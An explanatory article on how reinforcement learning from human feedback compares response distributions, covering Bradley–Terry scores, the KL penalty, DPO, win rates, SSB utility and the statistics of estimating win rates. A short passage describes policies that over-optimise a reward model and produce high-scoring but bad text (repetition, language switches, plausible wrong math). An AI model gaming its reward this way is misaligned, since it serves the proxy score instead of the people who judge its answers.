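# Preferences between action distributions in reinforcement learning and language-model alignment

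## Background: policies, comparisons and reward scores

A preference between action distributions is a judgement that one way of behaving, described by the probability of each possible action, is better than another. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It currently matters most for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Improving a model therefore means making some answers more likely and others less likely, and its trainers need a way to tell whether the new distribution of answers is better than the old one. The evidence usually comes from people choosing between two answers at a time.

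### States, actions and policies

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the information available before acting, here the room temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

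For a language model, the state is usually the whole prompt x, and the action is the whole response y. The policy π is the model itself, which gives every prompt a probability distribution over responses. The model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the full response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it.

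The language-model case is simpler than the thermostat in one respect. The thermostat's actions affect its later states, because turning on the heater changes the next temperature. In the standard setup for language models, the developer draws prompts from a dataset, and a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. An episode is one prompt and one response, with one score for the whole response.

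Take the prompt "How can I sleep better?" and pretend that the model can give only three responses:

- A, a short list of habits with a reason for each
- B, a single tip about keeping a regular bedtime
- C, a remark that sleep is important for health, which does not answer the question

Suppose the model gives A with probability 20%, B with 50% and C with 30%. These probabilities are its policy for this prompt. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts, but what follows doesn't depend on there being only three.

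### Why people compare two responses

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, which works for a thermostat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and cars in city traffic as cases where the right function is unclear. It also describes poorly designed rewards that led agents to collect intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or to leave a game early to avoid negative rewards. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about sleep either. The alternative is to have people judge the answers and infer the reward from their judgements.

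Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative choices, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and that they often keep grades, such as four points out of five, only as side information. One reason is that grading requires an agreed scale, while choosing between two texts side by side does not. One annotator's four may be another's three, and a single annotator's standard can drift over an afternoon. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) add in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that picking one of two responses is the easiest kind of feedback to implement.

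Comparisons are preferable to grades because they avoid the problem of the scale and are more convenient. People also often defend comparisons on the ground that it is easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. This is plausible, but it is a reason to have people judge answers rather than write them, so it supports grades just as well.

A bare choice between two responses doesn't show how much better the preferred one was. Some developers ask annotators to mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", though Lambert notes that they typically reduce the mark to a binary label before training. A comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred response was good, since an annotator who has to choose between two wrong answers still picks one. The two methods can also be combined, as in UltraFeedback,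 a widely used dataset that turns ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

People disagree about which response is better, so it is natural to summarize their choices as a probability. The pairwise preference probability, P(y ≻ y' | x), is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers response y to response y' for prompt x. Because the judge must choose one of the two, P(y' ≻ y | x) equals 1 − P(y ≻ y' | x).

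A table of such probabilities, one for every pair, is an awkward thing to train on. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, meaning one number for each action. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r(x, y), and the pairwise preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y')))

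The function on the right is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Equivalently, if a response's strength is the exponential of its score, a response of strength s beats a response of strength t with probability s / (s + t). Munos and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, which are also used to predict the result of a match from one number per player.

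Suppose A has strength 9, B strength 3 and C strength 1. Their scores are then log 9 ≈ 2.20, log 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0 (all logarithms here are natural). The scores of A and C differ by log 9, and a judge prefers A to C with probability 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The judge prefers A to B with probability 9 / (9 + 3) and B to C with probability 3 / (3 + 1), both 75%.

The first two of these figures determine the third. Odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model, so if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C. If real judges preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three results. The restriction tightens as more responses are compared. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but the model has only nine free numbers to describe them, because adding the same constant to all ten scores changes no probability. Lambert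 calls the assumption a useful approximation that often works well. It simplifies how people choose, and developers adopt it mainly because it turns comparisons into scores.

### The standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these elements. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied a similar method to Atari games, with people choosing between clips of play. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the training procedure that became standard for language models around the release of ChatGPT.

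The recipe starts from a model that developers have already trained to answer questions by imitating good answers. This model is the reference policy, written μ. The recipe then has three steps.

Developers collect comparisons by gathering prompts, having a model produce two or more responses to each, and asking people to choose. Lambert puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and many teams now use another language model as the judge instead.

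They then fit a reward model, which is a model that gives each single response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training adjusts its parameters so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. For each labelled pair, the quantity to minimise is

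−log P(chosen ≻ rejected | x)

with P computed from the two scores. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by log 9, this loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If it puts the chosen response behind by the same gap, the loss is −log 0.1, about 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Human judges never give a score at any point in this process. The scores are whatever numbers best explain the choices, and because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the data leave the general level of the scores for each prompt undetermined.

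Finally, they raise the expected reward. The language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert reports that InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage.

Left alone, the last step goes wrong. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, fitted on a limited sample, and a policy that chases its score hard enough finds texts that score well and read badly. Lambert's examples include endless repetition, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and arrives at a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt the objective is to maximise

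E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

where E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of responses drawn from π, and β is a number the developer sets. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) )

with the sum running over all responses y. In words: draw a response from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become than under the reference policy, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is especially large when the new policy often produces something that the reference policy almost never did, which is the case the penalty is there to discourage. Despite the everyday phrase "KL distance" it is not a true distance,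 since swapping π and μ generally changes the value. It is also easy to estimate in practice, because the developer needs only the probabilities that the two models give to texts the new one has just produced. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution, a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the sleep example, the multipliers are the strengths 9, 3 and 1 when β = 1, and halving β squares them.

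| | Score | Reference policy μ | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (list with reasons) | 2.20 | 20% | 50% | 77% |
| B (single tip) | 1.10 | 50% | 42% | 21% |
| C (no answer) | 0 | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Expected reward | | 0.99 | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| KL divergence from μ | | 0 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

Always giving A would earn the highest expected reward, 2.20, but its KL divergence from μ is log 5, about 1.61. With β = 1 that leaves a net value of 0.59, compared with 0.99 for not training at all and 1.28 for the mixture in the table. The penalty therefore keeps the trained model giving a mix of answers, even though the reward model scores A clearly highest.

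Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL-penalised objective but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage. It solves the objective's exact solution for the score, treating β · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) as the score of a response, and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones.

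The full pipeline is now one part of a longer process, in which developers of leading models run many rounds of training. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, they reward correctness directly and need no comparisons. They still depend on people's choices, or on a model that imitates those choices, for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity or tact.

### From single responses to whole distributions

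Suppose training with β = 1 has moved the model from the 20/50/30 split to the 50/42/8 split. Annotators compared A with B, B with C, and A with C. They could not compare the old split with the new one, because they judge texts and a split is a probability distribution. Comparing one answer from each policy is not enough to decide which policy is better, because the old policy still gives A 20% of the time and the new one still gives C 8% of the time, so the old policy sometimes gives the better answer.

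When people have only chosen between one response and another, their choices alone do not determine which distribution over responses they prefer, so a rule is needed to compare distributions. The standard pipeline compares the policies' average scores, 1.56 against 0.99, which assumes that single scores adequately summarize the choices. Munos and colleagues instead average the pairwise probabilities over responses drawn from the two policies.

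## How a preference between two distributions is defined

Munos and colleagues build up their average of pairwise probabilities in stages. Start with one response y and an opponent policy π'. Draw responses y' from the opponent and average the chance that a judge prefers y to each of them:

P(y ≻ π' | x) = Σ π'(y' | x) · P(y ≻ y' | x)

with the sum running over all responses y'. Then let y vary as well, by drawing it from a policy π:

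P(π ≻ π' | x) = Σ π(y | x) · P(y ≻ π' | x)

with the sum running over y. This number compares the two policies on a single prompt. To compare them in general, average once more over prompts, where ρ(x) is the probability of meeting prompt x:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ ρ(x) · P(π ≻ π' | x)

This last quantity, the win rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers the response from π when π and π' each write one response to a randomly chosen prompt. Munos and colleagues say that π wins against π' when the win rate is at least one half, so under this definition two evenly matched policies each win against the other.

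### A worked example

As an example, a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Judges prefer a to b with probability 0.7, a to c with probability 0.6, and b to c with probability 0.8. Each cell below gives the probability that a judge prefers the row's response to the column's.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The policy π gives a half the time and b half the time. The opponent π' gives b half the time and c half the time. Four pairings are therefore equally likely: a against b, a against c, b against b, and b against c. The win rate is their average:

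(0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.65

When both policies write b, the judge has two identical texts to choose from, and the pairing counts as half a win.

In matrix form, the win rate is πᵀMπ', where M is the table and the policies are written as lists of probabilities, π = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and π' = (0, 0.5, 0.5). Mπ' is (0.65, 0.65, 0.35), the win rates of a, b and c against π', and weighting these by π gives 0.65 again.

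No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits this table. Odds of 7 to 3 for a over b and 4 to 1 for b over c imply odds of 28 to 3 for a over c, a probability of about 0.90, but the table has 0.6. The win rate is still defined, because it depends only on the pairwise probabilities.

This definition also works when scores do fit the preferences. In the sleep example, answer A wins 74.5% of comparisons against the starting policy, B wins 52.5% and C wins 29.5%. The trained policy gives these answers with probabilities of 50%, 42% and 8%, so it wins about 62% of comparisons against the starting policy.

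### Antisymmetry and linearity

The two probabilities for any pair of responses add up to one, a property that Munos and colleagues call antisymmetry. A table comparing three responses therefore needs only three measured numbers instead of six. The property also holds for averages, so P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π). In the example, π' beats π 35% of the time. Two policies therefore can't both beat each other more than half the time. One policy's gain is always the other's loss, which lets game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

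Setting π' equal to π in the antisymmetry formula gives P(π ≻ π) = 1/2. Two responses from the same policy can still differ in quality. When π meets itself in the example, a beats b 70% of the time, but each copy of π is equally likely to be the one that produced a, so the advantage cancels. Win rates therefore have a fixed midpoint. A win rate of 62% already shows an improvement over the opponent, whereas an expected reward of 1.56 is informative only when compared with another policy's expected reward. Munos and colleagues publish a table of pairwise win rates for 14 models that summarise text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Every diagonal entry is 0.500, and the model they trained with ordinary RLHF beats its starting model in 99.0% of comparisons, so the mirror-image cell is 1.0%.

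The win rate is easy to work with because it is linear. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate of π is the average of the win rates of its individual responses, weighted by their probabilities under π. For example, if a policy facing π' moves ten percentage points of probability from c to a, its win rate rises by 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.35), or three percentage points, whatever the rest of the policy looks like. Each response's win rate against a fixed opponent can therefore serve as its reward, and no mixture of responses beats that opponent more often than the best single response does.

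These numbers apply only to a particular opponent, however. Against an opponent that always gives b, response a wins 70% of the time and b wins 50%. Against an opponent that always gives c, a wins 60% and b wins 80%. The best response therefore depends on the opponent.

The win rate is also linear in the opponent's probabilities. Linearity means that if a service tosses a coin for each request and sends it to one of two models, the service's win rate against any opponent is the average of the two models' win rates. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace any mixture of policies with a single policy that gives each response its average probability. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks instead generally produces a different policy.

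### Averaging over prompts

Most published win rates are averages over many prompts, and the average can hide a loss on some kinds of prompt. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a summary and half ask for a spreadsheet formula. The new model beats the old one 90% of the time on summaries and 20% of the time on formulas. Its average win rate is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, so it wins overall, even though the old model is much better for people who want formulas.

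The result also depends on ρ, the mix of prompts, which the evaluator chooses. With these two figures, the new model wins overall only if summaries make up more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the prompts. An evaluator who used 40% summaries and 60% formulas would report a win rate of 48% and conclude that the old model was better.

A policy that answers summaries like the new model and formulas like the old one would beat both. Against the old model it scores 0.9 on summaries and 0.5 on formulas, an average of 0.70, and against the new model it scores 0.5 and 0.8, an average of 0.65. Such a policy is possible in principle because a policy can choose a separate distribution for each prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that improves its summaries can worsen its formulas, and its overall win rate against the old model will still be above 0.5 as long as the gain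 is larger. Reporting P(π ≻ π' | x) by type of prompt would show both the gain and the loss.

### Lotteries and elections

Decades before language models, economists and voting theorists applied the same formula to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy's distribution over responses to one prompt is a lottery whose outcomes are texts.

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give the definition in its modern form. A function φ assigns a number to every pair of lotteries, and a person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and "bilinear" means that φ is linear in each lottery, so that

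φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b)

with the sum running over all pairs of outcomes. The observation that φ's values on certain outcomes fix all the others appears in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015), along with the point that skew-symmetry and linearity in one lottery already imply linearity in the other.

A win rate P becomes an SSB function after a change of scale. Swamy and colleagues use 2P − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when a policy is compared with itself. On this scale, the win rate of 0.65 in the a/b/c example becomes 0.3. Brandl and Brandt note that multiplying φ by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged.

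Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the average score of the outcomes in p. The standard RLHF pipeline compares average rewards in this way. Fishburn's version is more general because it drops two axioms of expected utility, transitivity and independence. Without transitivity, preferences between lotteries may run in a cycle. As Brandl and Brandt explain it, independence means that a person prefers p to q if and only if she also prefers a coin toss between p and some third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r.

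The a/b/c table breaks the independence axiom. Judges prefer a to b 70% of the time. Suppose one model writes a or c with equal probability, and another writes b or c with equal probability. The first model's win probabilities in the four pairings are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, which average to 0.5. The models tie, although they differ only in that one writes a where the other writes b. This happens because b beats c by a larger margin than a does, which offsets a's lead over b. Under expected utility, the first model would keep half of that lead. It would also keep half if the two models wrote c on the same occasions, as in Brandl and Brandt's version with a shared coin, because a would then meet b half the time and c would meet c the other half, giving a win rate of 0.6. But the win rate is defined with each model drawing its response separately.

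It is debatable whether this is a flaw. Fishburn's defenders point to experiments such as the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles violate independence, so a theory that describes people has to allow for such violations. This argument is weaker when the aim is to choose which of two models to release. A developer might reasonably want to exclude the effect of a habit that both models share, but that habit can still affect a comparison by win rate.

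The formula also appears in voting theory. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, to Fishburn in 1984. In this setting, each entry of M is a majority margin, the fraction of voters who prefer x to y minus the fraction who prefer y to x, and pᵀMq is the expected majority margin between two lotteries. Kreweras kept only the sign of each margin, so a 51% majority counted as much as a unanimous vote. Fishburn allowed either the full margins or only their signs. On the a/b/c table, Kreweras's rule would give π three certain wins and one tie, raising its win rate from 65% to 87.5%.

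Brandl and Brandt illustrate the margins with 100 delegates choosing among proposals for a national budget. Seventy delegates prefer proposal A to proposal B and 30 prefer B to A, a margin of 40. Proposal C loses to B by 10. A half-and-half mixture of A and C therefore beats B by (40 − 10) / 2 = 15, a win rate of 57.5%.

Under this rule, a delegate who ranks A above B and B above C prefers a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C over a guaranteed B, because the lottery gives her something better than B more often than something worse. The definition uses only choices between pairs, so it doesn't account for how much worse C is than B. The result would be the same even if C were a disastrous budget or, for a language model, a dangerous answer.

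Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that, in the budget case, linearity also rules out diminishing returns and departments whose spending works better in combination. The lottery interpretation fits a language model more naturally than a budget, because the model draws one response at random. But someone who asks five times for a cat name may want five different names, and a win rate that compares one response from each model at a time cannot capture that preference. Economists still use SSB utility, most recently in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026), which applies it to the random assignment of objects to people.

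### Ranking policies in reinforcement learning

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) noticed that evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of policies and keeps the best, uses only the policies' ranking and not their actual rewards. If people or a rule could rank the policies directly, nobody would have to design a reward function. Designing one is awkward in applications such as planning medical treatment, where the designer would have to assign a number to a patient's death.

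They had a preference between histories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and needed to extend it to policies, a step they called "lifting". Their rule is that π is better than π' if a history drawn from π is preferable to a history drawn from π' more often than the other way round. They compare the two probabilities, instead of checking whether one exceeds 50%, because their preferences may leave some pairs of histories incomparable. Suppose π produces the better history 40% of the time, π' does so 30% of the time, and the remaining 30% of pairs are incomparable. Then π is better, although it wins less than half the time. Counting each incomparable pair as half a win would give π 55% and make the rule match the definition of Munos and colleagues.

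Since the relation can contain cycles, Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked policies by how many others in the population each one beats, a method known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. This ranking always exists, but adding or removing a policy can change the order of the others. Their policies were deterministic, so the randomness in a history came from the starting state and the environment. With a language model, the randomness comes mainly from the model itself, which samples each token.

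*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's general goal differently, as finding a policy that complies as far as possible with a set of recorded preferences. A policy complies with a preference for one trajectory (another word for a history) over another if it produces the preferred one with higher probability. This condition compares two outcomes under one policy, whereas the win rate compares two policies. A policy that answered the sleep question with A 34% of the time, B 33.5% and C 32.5% would comply with all three preferences, but it would beat a policy that chose among the three at random only 50.3% of the time. The survey notes that the condition is typically not enough because the difference in probability can be tiny.

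### Whole responses or single tokens

The definitions of Munos and colleagues would work for any state and action, but applying them requires deciding what those are. Wirth and colleagues list three things an expert can compare (states, actions and whole trajectories) and show that comparisons of states or actions reduce to comparisons of trajectories. Smaller units can be quicker to judge. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, in favour of comparing states, that a single frame of a video game takes less time to judge than the full recording.

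Treating a language model's whole response as the action matches how people judge, but the model writes one token at a time. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. They argue that judging only whole responses makes it hard to tell which tokens deserve credit, and that small early mistakes can spread through a long answer.

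The difficulty is that nobody can sensibly prefer one token to another without knowing what comes next. "Keep" and "Try" are both fine ways to begin an answer about sleep. Nguyen and colleagues therefore score a token by the total reward to expect if the model writes that token and the reference policy writes the rest. In a variant, they subtract the average of this quantity over the tokens the model could have written at that point. They then put the scores into a Bradley–Terry formula:

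P(a ≻ a' | s, s') = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(s, a) − S(s', a')))

where S(s, a) is the score of token a after text s.

Two different states appear in the formula because the labels still come from comparisons of whole responses. The first nine tokens of the chosen response usually differ from the first nine of the rejected one, so part of the gap between their tenth tokens may be due to the earlier text. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with a weight that depends on the two earlier texts and not on the tokens being compared. In the version based on expected total reward, the weight falls below one when the chosen response was already ahead, so that the tenth token isn't credited for the first nine.

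The method's weak point is its assumption that a label on a whole response applies at every step. A chosen response can contain a bad sentence, and a rejected one can start well. Nguyen and colleagues report better quality, steadier training and more varied output than rival methods on instruction following, summarisation, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. Those results support the method as a way to train models, but they are not evidence that judges would prefer the individual tokens, because no judge compared them. A win rate between two next-token distributions would also depend on who writes the rest of the response, while a win rate between distributions over whole responses can be checked by showing the responses to people.

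### "Action preferences" in a softmax policy

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning uses the phrase "action preference" for something unrelated to judges. There, each action a has a number H(a), and the policy turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b)

with the sum running over all actions b. The learner adjusts H as rewards come in. A language model has a close equivalent in the numbers it computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

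In the sleep example, action preferences H of 0 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.41 for C produce the starting policy of 20%, 50% and 30%. B has the highest preference in Sutton and Barto's sense, but judges prefer A to B 75% of the time. H describes what the model tends to do, while the pairwise probabilities describe what people think of the result.

The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is so similar. With only two actions, the softmax function is the logistic function of the difference between their numbers, which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Some training methods exploit the resemblance on purpose. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, the predicted chance that judges prefer one trajectory to another is

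π(τ)^α / (π(τ)^α + π(τ')^α)

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ and α is a positive constant. With α = 1, the starting policy in the sleep example would predict that judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. Training on labelled pairs reduces the error by making A more likely relative to B, until the model's own probabilities predict the judges' choices.

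## Estimating win rates from people, judge models and learned models

The win rate averages over every prompt and every pair of responses, which are too many to list for a real language model, so an evaluator estimates it by sampling. In each of n rounds, the evaluator draws a new prompt from ρ, has each model write one response, shows both responses to a randomly chosen judge, and records 1 if the judge picks the response from π and 0 if not. The estimated win rate is the fraction of 1s.

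### How many comparisons are enough

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any n. For a given prompt and pair of responses, the expected record is P(y ≻ y' | x), and averaging that over the random draws gives P(π ≻ π') by definition. The evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities the models give their responses or assume that the preferences can be represented by scores.

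A single estimate can still be off by chance. Each round works like a toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p, the true win rate, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Near p = 0.5, an interval of ±2 percentage points therefore requires

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

independent comparisons. Halving the interval to ±1 point takes four times as many, about 9,600.

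Munos and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons for each cell of their table of 14 summarisation models and give an interval of at most ±2.3 points. This is precise enough to show that their RLHF model beats its starting model, with a win rate of 99.0%, but not to separate it from a rival against which it wins 50.1% of the time. The table also contains 91 pairs of models, so even with correct 95% intervals, four or five of the intervals could miss the true value. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts its significance tests for the number of pairs compared.

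A binary label is a single draw from the underlying preference probability for a pair of responses, which makes that probability hard to estimate, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. The win rate, however, needs only the average over pairs, and a vote on a new pair usually improves that estimate more than another vote on an old one. In the a/b/c example, the variance of a single vote is 0.2275, of which 0.2150 comes from disagreement between judges about the same pair and 0.0125 from differences between pairs. The standard error is therefore 1.5 points with one vote on each of 1,000 pairs, and 1.8 points with ten votes on each of 100 pairs.

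A win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 40% of comparisons, loses 25% and ties 35%. Counting each tie as half a win, as the definition does for identical responses, gives a win rate of 57.5%. Excluding ties gives 40/65, or 61.5%. Both methods are valid, but their results aren't comparable.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Responses are easy to generate, so an evaluator might have each model write four responses to every prompt and compare all 16 pairs. The average result is still unbiased, because each comparison has the right expected value. But the 16 results are not independent, since they come from only eight responses. If one of the new model's responses contains a glaring error, it will probably lose all four of its comparisons, and a calculation that treats the results as independent counts that error four times.

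Statisticians have studied averages of this kind since Wassily Hoeffding's work on "U-statistics" in 1948. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) applies the theory to comparisons between AI agents. In one benchmark it mentions, the p-value for an all-pairs comparison rose from below 0.001 to 0.04 when the analysis accounted for pairs that shared items.

Comparisons that share a prompt also give a larger standard error than the same number of comparisons on different prompts, if win rates vary between prompts. In the earlier example, the new model wins 90% of the time on summaries and 20% on spreadsheet formulas, with half the prompts of each kind. An evaluator with 100 prompts and 16 comparisons per prompt has 1,600 results, and the coin-toss formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The true figure is about 3.6 points, even if the 16 comparisons have nothing in common except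 the prompt, because a sample of 100 prompts may happen to contain too many summaries. The extra comparisons still help, since one comparison on each of the 100 prompts would give a standard error of 5.0 points, but one comparison on each of 1,600 different prompts would reduce it to 1.2.

The usual remedy is to average the results for each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the variation between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these "clustered" standard errors. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy in simulations where five judges compared the same two responses to each prompt. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win probability only 83–84% of the time when calculated as if the judgments were independent, and 94–95% of the time when clustered by prompt.

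### Training a preference model

Training a language model can take far more comparisons than people can supply, so developers fit a model to the comparisons they have. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Developers train it with the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model, −log P(chosen ≻ rejected | x), but the probability doesn't have to come from a difference between two scores.

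To see what the training aims at, take one pair and suppose that a fraction p of the population prefers y to y'. If the model outputs q, its average loss on this pair is

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. With unlimited labels and a network flexible enough to treat every pair separately, the model therefore learns the population's preference probability. The policy that produced the data determines how often each pair appears, and so its weight in the total loss, but the minimum for each pair stays at q = p. As Munos and colleagues note, this means the ideal preference model is the same whichever policies generated the responses, as long as they could have produced the pair.

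Nash Learning from Human Feedback trained a preference model by prompting a language model to say which of two summaries was better, converting one of its output logits into a probability, and fine-tuning it on 92,820 human comparisons. Accuracy improved as the model grew from 110 million to 3 billion parameters, and only slightly more at 11 billion. On test comparisons with especially reliable human labels, the 3-billion-parameter preference model agreed with the human label about 78% of the time, against 76% for a reward model of the same size.

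Two points is a modest advantage, and accuracy isn't the most relevant measure here. A preference model's prediction counts as correct if it favours the response that the person chose, whether it gives that response a probability of 51% or 99%. A win rate averages the probabilities, so a model that outputs 90% whenever 60% of people prefer a response will badly exaggerate win rates without losing any accuracy.

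To estimate a win rate with a trained preference model, the developer samples responses from both policies and averages the model's outputs. This removes the noise of individual votes, which in the a/b/c example would cut the variance from 0.2275 to 0.0125. The model runs once per pair, so comparing each of 100 responses from one policy with each of 100 from another takes 10,000 runs. A reward model needs only 200 runs to score all the responses.

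Drawing more samples doesn't remove the preference model's own errors. The error in the win rate is the average of the model's errors over the pairs that the two policies produce, so if no pair is off by more than three percentage points, the win rate isn't either. But developers usually measure these errors on data from an older policy. Suppose the model overrates bulleted answers by 30 points, and this affects 1% of the pairs in the test data. That shifts the win rate by only 0.3 points, which is easy to miss. If training then makes the policy use bullets so often that the error affects 40% of the pairs, the shift grows to 12 points. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model trained on limited data still depends on where the data came from, because it is less accurate where it has seen few examples. The same weakness matters when a program uses the model to pick the best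 of several samples.

Labels are also noisy, and a network can memorise a single vote as though everybody agreed with it. Kim and colleagues address this by training on a pessimistic version of each preference probability. Given an estimate q, they allow the true value to lie anywhere within √(ρ · q(1 − q)) of it, where the developer sets ρ, and use the value in that range that gives the current policy the highest loss. With q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the range is about ±15 points. This discourages the policy from becoming confident about pairs on which people are split. In their tests on UltraFeedback with deliberately corrupted preferences, the method was more robust to the noise than existing variants of DPO.

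A single vote gives q = 0 or q = 1. The range then has zero width, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. It therefore adds nothing when the label is least informative, unless the developer first replaces the 1 with something like 0.95. Kim and colleagues suggest better sources for q, such as averaging several annotators' votes, asking a judge model repeatedly, or using the probabilities a judge model assigns to its possible verdicts.

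### What a reward model learns from the same data

A reward model gives each response a single score. If no set of scores fits the preferences, the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs appear most often in the training data. Suppose a policy π writes both responses in every pair and labels are unlimited. Munos and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then reproduce each response's true win rate against π, even if the scores are wrong about every individual pair of different responses.

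The proof rests on one line. Write P_BT for the probabilities that the scores imply. If the score of a response z rises slightly, the average log-likelihood of the data changes at a rate of

π(z) · [ P(z ≻ π) − P_BT(z ≻ π) ]

If z wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit the expression must be zero for every response that π can produce, so the two win rates are equal.

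For the a/b/c example, the table compares the judges' actual preferences with the best Bradley–Terry fits to data from two sampling policies. The first policy produces each response a third of the time, and the second produces a, b and c 10%, 10% and 80% of the time.

| | Judges | Fit, equal thirds | Fit, mostly c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 70% | 57% | 36% |
| a preferred to c | 60% | 73% | 64% |
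| b preferred to c | 80% | 67% | 76% |

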